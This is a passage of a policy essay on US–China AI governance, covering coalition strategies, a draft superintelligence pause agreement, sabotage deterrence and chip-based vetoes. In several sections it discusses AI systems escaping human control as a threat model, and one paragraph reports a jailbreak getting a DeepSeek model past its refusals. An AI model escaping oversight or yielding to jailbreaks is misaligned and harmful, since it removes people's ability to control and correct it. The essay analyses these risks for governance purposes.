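The measured lag leaves out both countries' unreleased models. Suppose the United States leads by six months in public models, and its best unreleased model is five months ahead of its best public one. If China's best unreleased model is two months ahead of its best public one, the true American lead is nine months. If it is eight months ahead, the true lead is three months.

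There is some evidence that each side has more capable models than it has made public. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, only to selected partners. Anthropic also reports that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones private.

If the true lead were 15 months, American developers could gain an extra year and still be three months ahead. They could also wait longer before slowing down, which would let them do more of their safety work on the models that matter most. Two extra years would still be out of reach if China kept up the old American pace. Hiding models would itself slow China a little, because Chinese developers couldn't copy the answers of models they can't use.

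A hidden lead is an unreliable basis for planning, though. The American government would know its own unreleased models but would have to guess at China's, and an error of six months could mean there was no lead at all. Theft of the model weights could also erase the lead in a day.

### The entente strategy

The leading state could use its lead in AI to slow down. Amodei proposed a different use in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He called the strategy "entente", a name taken from a then-forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing the supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return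 for their support, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Eventually, its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

At its best, this plan supplies a reward for joining that safety itself can't, because a coalition can keep medicines, chips and economic growth for its members. In the earlier bargaining example, the essential state lost 30 by taking part. If it would lose 35 by staying out, 20 in missed benefits and 15 from facing a much stronger military opponent, it would be better off joining. The coalition would then get the state's consent after all, by making refusal worse over several years.

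Amodei has since revised the strategy. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released strong models in early 2025, he argued that export controls had become even more important for keeping democracies ahead. According to The Decoder, he added a limit in January 2026, and his central demand was that democracies avoid uses of AI that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the fullest version. Coalition members would share chips and manufacturing equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, agree on compatible safety tests, spread the economic benefits, and defend one another against hostile AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit less natural partners that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually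 join, but thinks the coalition would be worth having even if some regimes never did, because it could "contain and outcompete" them.

Others have reached similar conclusions. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) urged the United States to work with allies to secure a democratic advantage in frontier AI. LawAI, a research organisation, published Chips for Peace, a plan for the United States and its democratic allies to use their lead to set up rules and institutions against extreme risks while spreading prosperity.

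Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, takes the idea furthest. The coalition would offer China AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. Then it would use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, so that Chinese citizens could build a movement for democracy. Corr means this as praise, but it shows why Chinese leaders might refuse an offer that would make their country richer. If they believe the offer would weaken their hold on power, they may demand far more than 30 for their consent. In his June version, Amodei says each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, yet the ban on AI-powered repression would require the Chinese government to give up a method of rule it already uses.

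### Racing for the lead, and the coalition's boundary

The best-known reply is *The Hopium Wars* by Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tegmark argues that the entente strategy creates the danger it is supposed to manage. If the West races to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as people), China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an ordinary arms race. Both sides lose if either finishes, he argues, because developers are closer to building such AI than to knowing how to control it.

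The dispute depends partly on how likely a winner is to lose control. In the race model described earlier, a state with a 75% chance of winning prefers racing to a joint pause only if that probability is below about 5%. Scher and colleagues note that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%. His estimate includes other risks, but if loss of control accounts for most of it, the model implies that even he should prefer a joint pause. He might answer that no trustworthy joint pause is available, and in the same model a state whose rival is building always does better to build as well. He might also think that the model's small penalty for losing greatly understates how bad rule by an AI-powered autocracy would be.

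Tegmark proposes instead that each country set safety standards for its own sake, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools they can control. Anyone who wanted to build general intelligence would first have to show, in numbers, that it was safe, as jet engine makers show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Once the United States and China had each set such standards, they would have a reason to coordinate their rules and press other countries to follow.

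If the Chinese government fears losing control as much as Tegmark does, his plan is excellent, because China would restrain itself without being paid to. If China is less afraid, American standards would bind only Americans. Tegmark is persuasive about the danger of racing but says much less about how to deal with a rival that keeps racing.

Anthropic argues nearly the opposite about racing. Its paper warns that a close race pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate, so a large lead should make caution easier. This is plausible only if the leader uses its lead to be cautious. The 2024 strategy depended on scaling quickly, and a coalition that must keep scaling to stay ahead can never slow down. Amodei's later call for a slower pace fits the argument for a lead better than his original essay did.

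A different objection applies even if the coalition wins the race comfortably. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, observes that an engineered disease or an AI system that escaped control would threaten people whichever side their government is on. A coalition can inspect and regulate its members, but it cannot see what happens in the laboratories of a country it excludes. Ryan adds that outsiders have little reason to respect rules they did not help to write. He contrasts the coalition with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear inspections that support it, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

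In the terms of the definition, Ryan's point is that v(S) stays at zero for limits on dangerous AI when the coalition S leaves out a state that can break them. His remedy is a UN process to design verification and a broadly legitimate body to restrict the most dangerous systems, but this doesn't remove that state's veto either. A wider body might win the state's consent more easily, but the state could still refuse UN inspectors, just as it could refuse American ones. Ryan notes that in 2001, after a decade of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

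### Force against states outside an agreement

If most of the capable states joined an agreement, they could try to make states outside it comply. The most detailed proposal for doing this is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades.

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their theoretical speed, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster within the limit could not easily break the ban.

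The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes offering states outside the agreement supervised access to members' computing power, technical help and help paying for monitoring. States that still refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment and could not sell AI services to members. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

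If a state nevertheless moved towards superintelligence, members would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. In extreme cases they could destroy the hardware. A member that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and would face the same measures if it then began to race towards superintelligence.

This would be a formidable way to deal with most countries, but it can't replace China's consent, because the draft makes China a party to the agreement. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto over its decisions, and inspectors from either country could block any training run that needed approval. The team thinks that if both countries and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art chips. If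 China stayed out, the agreement would face a state that already makes its own chips and has nuclear weapons, and the last steps of escalation would risk war.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. So under an agreement with China, other states would become essential later, unless its members used that time to bring them in or keep chips away from them.

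Scher and colleagues cite North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments treat states that pursue forbidden technology. North Korea is a discouraging precedent because it built and tested nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. The world has lived with a few North Korean bombs, but the team considers a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

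### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The draft acknowledges that counting only new chips would not be enough, even though they will soon outnumber old ones. The risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A thousand hidden H100s running at half speed could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks. A thousand chips is less than 1% of the AI chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024. A run of that size would not produce a superintelligence today, since some developers had already exceeded it by 2025, but it would break the limit.

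China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some of its chips, so Scher and colleagues don't trust governments to declare their chips voluntarily either. They propose tracing chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They think large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, which is one of their reasons for acting soon.

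They also concede that leaving existing chips in place may make it too easy to break out of the agreement quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft leaves them in place so people can keep using today's AI, and relies on inspection and members' willingness to act.

Better algorithms are an even larger problem. The draft assumes that they cut the computing power required by a factor of three each year, about the same rate as in the earlier calculation of China's delay. After three years, the permitted cluster of 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ run in about eight weeks instead of four years. If the trend continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and the draft expresses doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Progress also comes in jumps. The draft cites an estimate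 that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing power required by a factor of seven.

For this reason, the draft bans research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so members could monitor them through interviews and whistleblower schemes. But a state that refused to join could keep its own researchers working. The team expects a rogue state with few chips to need many years of research to overcome the members' advantage in computing power. China has far more chips and researchers than such a state, so the members would have much less time if China refused to join.

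### Safety methods a rival could adopt

Safety research could avoid the enforcement problem by making restraint unnecessary. If researchers anywhere found and published a cheap, reliable way to control advanced AI, China could use it without joining an agreement. Premise 5 would then be false for loss of control, because the world would have an alternative to restraint.

Tegmark gives a good reason why a company should publish such a method even if it cares only about itself. A company that loses the race is much better off if the winner can control its own system. The argument is weaker for methods that also make a system more capable.

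Whether a racing rival would adopt a published method depends on how much the method would slow it down and how dangerous the rival thinks its system is. In the race model, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −1 and disaster is worth −9. Suppose the leader already uses the method and both states have an even chance of winning, but adopting the method would slow the rival down and cut its chance to 40%.

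If the rival believes that the method lowers the winner's risk of disaster from 20% to 5%, its expected payoff rises from −1.2 to −0.64, so it adopts the method. If it believes that the risk falls from 4% to 1%, its expected payoff falls from −0.24 to −0.29, so it does not adopt it. The method cuts the risk by three-quarters in both cases, and would be worth adopting in both if it imposed no burden on the rival. Researchers who make a safety method less burdensome may therefore do as much good as those who make it more effective.

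The record so far is not encouraging. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. US government testers found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Developers know how to train models to refuse such requests, but not all of them do it thoroughly.

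However, these figures concern misuse, which mostly harms people other than the developer. A government has a stronger reason to adopt a method of control, because its own country would be at risk first.

A method must also exist before anyone can adopt it. Some companies hope that AI systems will do much of the research themselves, which would make even a few extra months valuable. If AI can speed up safety research tenfold, six months might achieve what would otherwise take five years. Scher and colleagues doubt that this will work, because early systems may not be capable enough to solve the hardest problems, and those that are may not be trustworthy. They say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short. If they are right, the American lead is far too small.

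### Defences against cyber and biological attacks

Cyber defence is the strongest example of a good that can be supplied without a refusing state. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to look for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. A lead of a few months is valuable here because defenders can publish repairs before equally capable models spread.

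China has strong reason to install the repairs, because updating a browser costs almost nothing and Chinese banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones. China's intelligence services might regret losing flaws they could have exploited, but they could not stop anyone else from installing the repairs.

The defence is much weaker for hospital equipment, factory controls and other machines that their owners rarely update. Scher and colleagues expect a period in which AI systems can attack important infrastructure before anyone has finished hardening it. For these machines, the date a refusing state's developers publish a capable model matters a great deal.

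Amodei warns that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage and a catastrophe could be much worse. He also notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Governments can move faster in an emergency, as they did with the first Covid-19 vaccines, but even those took most of a year. A lead of four to seven months is too short to prepare for every disease a capable model might help somebody design.

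A refusing state could undo a coalition's precautions by letting its developers publish such a model, but it would gain very little by doing so. Terrorists could use the model against the state's own people, and the state could forbid publication without giving up the model. An agreement to forbid publication should therefore require far smaller concessions than one to stop development.

Defence offers the least protection against loss of control. The best hope is that a coalition could use better AI to find and contain the system that escaped. This might work if the escaped system were only slightly more capable than today's. But if the coalition had halted AI development at a safe level, it would be relying on weaker AI to fight a stronger one. If it had kept its lead by building more powerful systems, it would have run the same risk of losing control. Scher and colleagues also think that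 a superintelligence could invent technologies that nobody had prepared for.

### The refusing state's veto, risk by risk

Premise 5 is false for much of cyber defence and mostly true for preventing loss of control of a system that the refusing state builds. The table covers the case where the refusing state has China's present abilities and the United States and its allies cooperate without it. "After a delay" means once the refusing state can create the danger itself. Chip controls may put that off by months, or perhaps by two or three years.

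| Risk | What the others can do alone | Is the refusing state essential? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of a system that a coalition member builds | Slow or stop their own projects | Not essential |
| Loss of control of a system that the refusing state builds | Delay it with chip controls, and publish safety methods it may or may not use | Essential only after a delay |
| Loss of control of a system that a third country builds | Withhold chips, until the refusing state can supply them instead | Essential only after a delay |
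| Cyberattacks on software that owners update quickly | Find and repair flaws before capable models spread | Not essential |
| Cyberattacks on equipment that owners rarely update | Replace or isolate some of it in time | Essential only after a delay |
| Biological attacks with help from a published model | Prepare vaccines and other defences, probably too slowly | Essential only after a delay |
| Theft or publication of a dangerous model that the refusing state already holds | Very little, since nobody can recall the copies | Essential |
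| Accidents that only the refusing state knows about | Learn of some through intelligence work | Essential |

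## When the dominant state is also a holdout

The five premises assume that the dominant state wants the public good and that another state blocks it. This assumption is doubtful for limits on AI development. American developers are the closest to building the systems that such limits would forbid, so the limits depend on American restraint at least as much as on Chinese restraint. Yet President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States would not allow anything that controlled or stifled the technology.

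If the dominant state doesn't want the good, there may be nothing to bargain over. In the earlier example, limits were worth 100 to the dominant state and cost it 10, so it could pay for the other state's consent. Suppose it instead values the limits at 20 and would lose 80 by accepting them. An agreement would then leave it 60 worse off, and the other state, which still loses 30, can't compensate it. Even if the other state valued the limits at 100, it would gain only 50 after its own costs, less than the 60 the dominant state would need.

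Dominance makes this kind of refusal harder to overcome. The bigger its lead, the more the leader gives up by stopping, and few states have the means to pay or threaten it. In the race model too, the leader is the state most likely to reject a pause.

### American positions since 2025

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. It was not binding and set no limits on development, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Britain objected instead that the text was too vague about global governance and neglected national security.

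The American position became more explicit at the United Nations that September, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration was nonetheless willing to use AI to police a treaty. A day earlier, Trump had offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance.

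A year later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the president said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also ruled out "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

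On 19 November, Trump addressed the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he opposes "robust regulation", which would rule out strict American rules as well as international ones.

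Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes more of the speech. Trump said that the technology was bringing prosperity and growth to people everywhere, that the United States led the world in it, and that its few "bad elements" needed careful management. A government that believes all this will expect limits to sacrifice a lot and achieve almost nothing, so its refusal is consistent with its beliefs. Anyone who thinks loss of control is likely will see the refusal as reckless, because they disagree with the government about the size of the risk.

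Trump has not been entirely consistent. On the day of the APEC speech, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). The next day he said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). SI means "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist quoted in the same article, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That reading fits most of Trump's statements.

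A later government could decide differently. Britain waited decades for the United States to agree to mutual searches of suspected slave ships, and got that agreement soon after the American government changed. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. One member's demand is weak evidence that policy will change, but it shows that American interests don't determine a single policy.

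### Chinese proposals and Chinese restraint

China asks for more international governance than the United States will accept. In July 2025, three days after the White House published a plan for winning the AI race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Li said that countries' AI rules were too fragmented, and he worried that the technology would become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Xi repeated the proposal at the APEC meeting in South Korea that November and spoke of making AI a public good for the international community.

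Xi used "public good" differently from the economists. He meant wide access to AI, which a supplier can withhold. An organisation that spreads technology and agrees on standards could help poorer countries without stopping anyone from building a dangerous system.

China has not offered to slow down either. A State Council plan of August 2025 called for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Chinese government presents AI as a source of growth and better public services, and suspects that foreign calls for restraint are meant to keep China behind. The commerce ministry made that complaint about Amodei's essay.

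Still, Chinese leaders speak about the danger more readily than Trump does. When Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China risks little by urging safeguards as long as it can rely on the United States to refuse them. The Soviet Union likewise called for a ban on atomic weapons in 1946 while it was building its own. China may still be sincere, but only an American offer of mutual limits would show how much restraint it would accept.

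Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the two countries have different reasons for rejecting enforceable agreements: the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The argument about the United States is less convincing. American law can't restrain Chinese companies, so a United States that feared Chinese AI would have a reason to want a treaty. Chatham House expects serious governance to come only after a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which can do great damage and still leave governments able to respond. Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for loss of control, because governments might not be able to recover from the first one.

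### Vetoes by sabotage

Even if neither government will agree to stop, each might be able to stop the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state that made a bid for AI dominance.

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts with a state that sees its rival close to building superintelligence. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone may suffer if it loses control. Either prospect is bad enough to justify an attack, which could begin with spying and covert tampering and escalate to cyberattacks on power or cooling and finally to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the relationship between the AI powers.

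A veto by sabotage prevents building, whereas a refusal to sign a treaty leaves everyone free to build. A weaker state could also use sabotage against the dominant one, because disrupting a data centre requires much less than matching it. If sabotage were reliable, neither state would be essential to the limits as defined earlier, since either could restrain itself and stop the other by force.

Deterrence depends on how likely the rival is to notice the project in time and how likely its attack is to work. Suppose a government gains 100 if its project succeeds and loses 50 if the rival stops it. If the rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project and a 75% chance of stopping it once it notices, it will stop the project 60% of the time. The government's expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50, or 10, so it goes ahead. If both chances rise to 90%, the rival will stop the project 81% of the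 time and the expected payoff falls to −21.5, so the government does better not to start.

The rival must also prefer attacking to doing nothing. Suppose it would lose 200 if the project succeeded and 2,000 in a war. A covert cyberattack with a 75% chance of success and a 5% risk of war would prevent an average loss of 150 and add an average loss of 100, so the threat is believable. A missile strike might have a 90% chance of success but a 20% risk of war. It would prevent an average loss of 180 and add an average loss of 400, so a government that expected only a strike could reasonably ignore the threat.

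These conditions are hard to meet. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't tell whether it is training a superintelligence or a better chatbot, and an algorithmic breakthrough might need no new buildings. The target can also keep copies of its model in several places. The cyberattack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and later enriched far more uranium than before.

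Soon after the paper appeared, the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out another weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat to retaliate after an attack, so it succeeds when everyone waits. Sabotage has to happen before the feared system exists, on uncertain evidence and possibly against a nuclear-armed state. A government that expects to lose its chance soon has a reason to strike early, which is Powell's commitment problem again.

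Abecassis, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, objected in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the point at which rivals should act is too unclear and may come too late. If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, rivals may have little time to act between the first clear sign and a finished superintelligence. An earlier trigger would leave more time, but it would cover work that American and Chinese companies already do every day, so each government would have to either attack now or admit that it would not enforce the trigger.

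Hendrycks and his co-authors anticipated some of these problems. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection to prevent attacks based on mistakes. Part of their argument is also a prediction that states will resort to sabotage, which could be correct even if sabotage is dangerous. But most of their remedies require the rivals to cooperate, and two governments able to agree on inspections and forbidden projects would be close to a treaty. Sabotage seems more likely to delay a reckless project than to maintain limits for decades.

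Wang has not softened his view of the danger since becoming Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA, he wrote in an essay of 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

### Vetoes built into chips

A less violent way to give each state a veto over the other's projects would be to build the veto into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a processor to AI chips that monitors how the chip is used and enforces rules, and a sealed enclosure that protects the chip and processor from tampering. The rules could, for example, limit how much computing power a training run may use without a licence.

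The processor would accept a new rule or licence only with the right digital signatures, which are codes that nobody can produce without a secret key. If large runs needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either government could block a run by withholding its signature. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion paper by Aarne and Petrie (2025), considers both agreements enforced through such signed updates and agreements in which the chips only help to verify compliance.

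The number of signatures required determines how strict the system is. Suppose each government would approve 70% of proposed runs, independently of the others. If two must sign, 49% of runs go ahead. If all five must sign, only 17% do, and if any three of the five are enough, 84% do. But under that last rule, the other three governments could approve a run that both the United States and China opposed, which neither would be likely to accept. As with treaties, there is a good case for giving a formal veto only to states that already have a practical one.

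A veto over each run could also enable extortion. If an American run to develop medicines were worth 60, China could withhold its signature until it received half. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on the rules beforehand. Any run that met the rules could then start automatically, and signatures would be necessary only to change them.

They would also have to decide what happens if cooperation breaks down. Licences that expired monthly would stop large runs soon after a quarrel, but each country's AI industry would then depend on the other's goodwill. Permanent licences would avoid that dependence, but a government that wanted stricter rules would lose most of its leverage.

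The chips appeal to China because they might prove how much computing power a run used without revealing the model weights. That would answer much of the objection to inspection that Chatham House describes, but China would still have to trust the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden means of control. Petrie and colleagues want the designs to be open so that every government can examine them, but examining a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

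The 2025 papers describe a system that nobody had yet built into commercial AI chips. The sealed enclosure would have to resist a government laboratory with years to work on it, which is much harder than resisting a thief. Both countries would have to fit the system to the chips they make, and either remove or monitor the millions of existing chips that lack it. As algorithms improved, smaller groups of chips would become dangerous, so the licensing threshold would have to keep falling.

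Above all, both governments would have to agree to install the system. Once it was in place, a refusal by either one would stop a dangerous run, but until then a refusal would still block the limits. A United States that rejects international control of AI is unlikely to give China a key to American data centres.

### What the summits of 2026 produced

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to the official site gov.cn. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue at that point, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it.

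The dialogue resumed an earlier effort that, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, had been frozen for two years after the last official talks in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that those talks went badly partly because the United States sent technical experts to Geneva, while China sent mostly political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, however, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, a precedent that Malay Mail (2026) also mentions.

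In Washington in September 2026, the presidents defined the dialogue more clearly and added a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and its next session would be held by November. Both governments announced the channel, but Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose.

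The two accounts differed over the name. According to the American fact sheet, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and China's official account of the next summit went back to "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is minor, but it shows that one government's summary is not reliable evidence of what the other accepted.

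That next summit was in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on remote access to chips. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The article attributes this to Xi alone, and the only new agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

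The next day, Bessent described a more specific result, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included what he described. The Chinese account from Xinhua does not include it either, though Xi's general call for human control is compatible with it.

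The evidence for an agreement on minimum guardrails is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the claim to an NBC interview in which Trump also said that the leaders had not defined the term. The Chinese account doesn't mention guardrails, and the White House had not yet issued a statement on the meeting when Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026) appeared. Yet on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that included a promise of talks on nuclear risks, so the leaders could evidently put a commitment in writing when they wanted to.

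### Agreement without limits on capability

| Result | Official confirmation | How contributions combine | Does it limit what either state can build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments | Sum, since each adds to what the other knows | No |
| Incident channel | Both governments | Sum, except for accidents that only one government knows about | No |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's account; China confirms only a general call for human control | Mutual restraint in how states use AI | No |
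| Minimum guardrails | None beyond Trump's reported remarks | Unclear without a definition | Unknown |

None of the three results with known content limits what either country can build, as one would expect from the bargaining examples. A warning about an accident helps both sides and requires neither to give up its AI programme, so neither has to be compensated for agreeing. Similarly, in the early 1960s American officials shared the general idea of permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union to encourage it to adopt them, while both countries kept building more weapons.

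The promise about military decisions is a partial exception, because keeping a person involved may put a military at a disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. He also warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. A state could nominally keep the promise by having an officer approve whatever the system recommends, and the other state would have almost no way to detect this. Both countries also remain free to develop weapons that could act alone and to remove the human from decisions during a war.

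According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the promise had "nothing to do with competition" and that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the American government shares that view, not limiting AI capability was a condition of the agreement.

Neither government has publicly proposed a limit on capability to the other, so we can't conclude that they would have rejected one. They may have started with easier subjects to build trust, as rivals often do. But the dialogue was not obviously heading towards limits in November. Brookings lists how the talks relate to chip export controls as an unsettled question. If China made lifting the controls a condition for going further, the talks would face the conflict between denial and coercion.

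Testing is the subject that comes closest to capability. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Exchanging methods would not restrict either side. A mutual promise not to release any model that failed an agreed test would restrict both and help against misuse, but each government could still build such a model and keep it for its own use.
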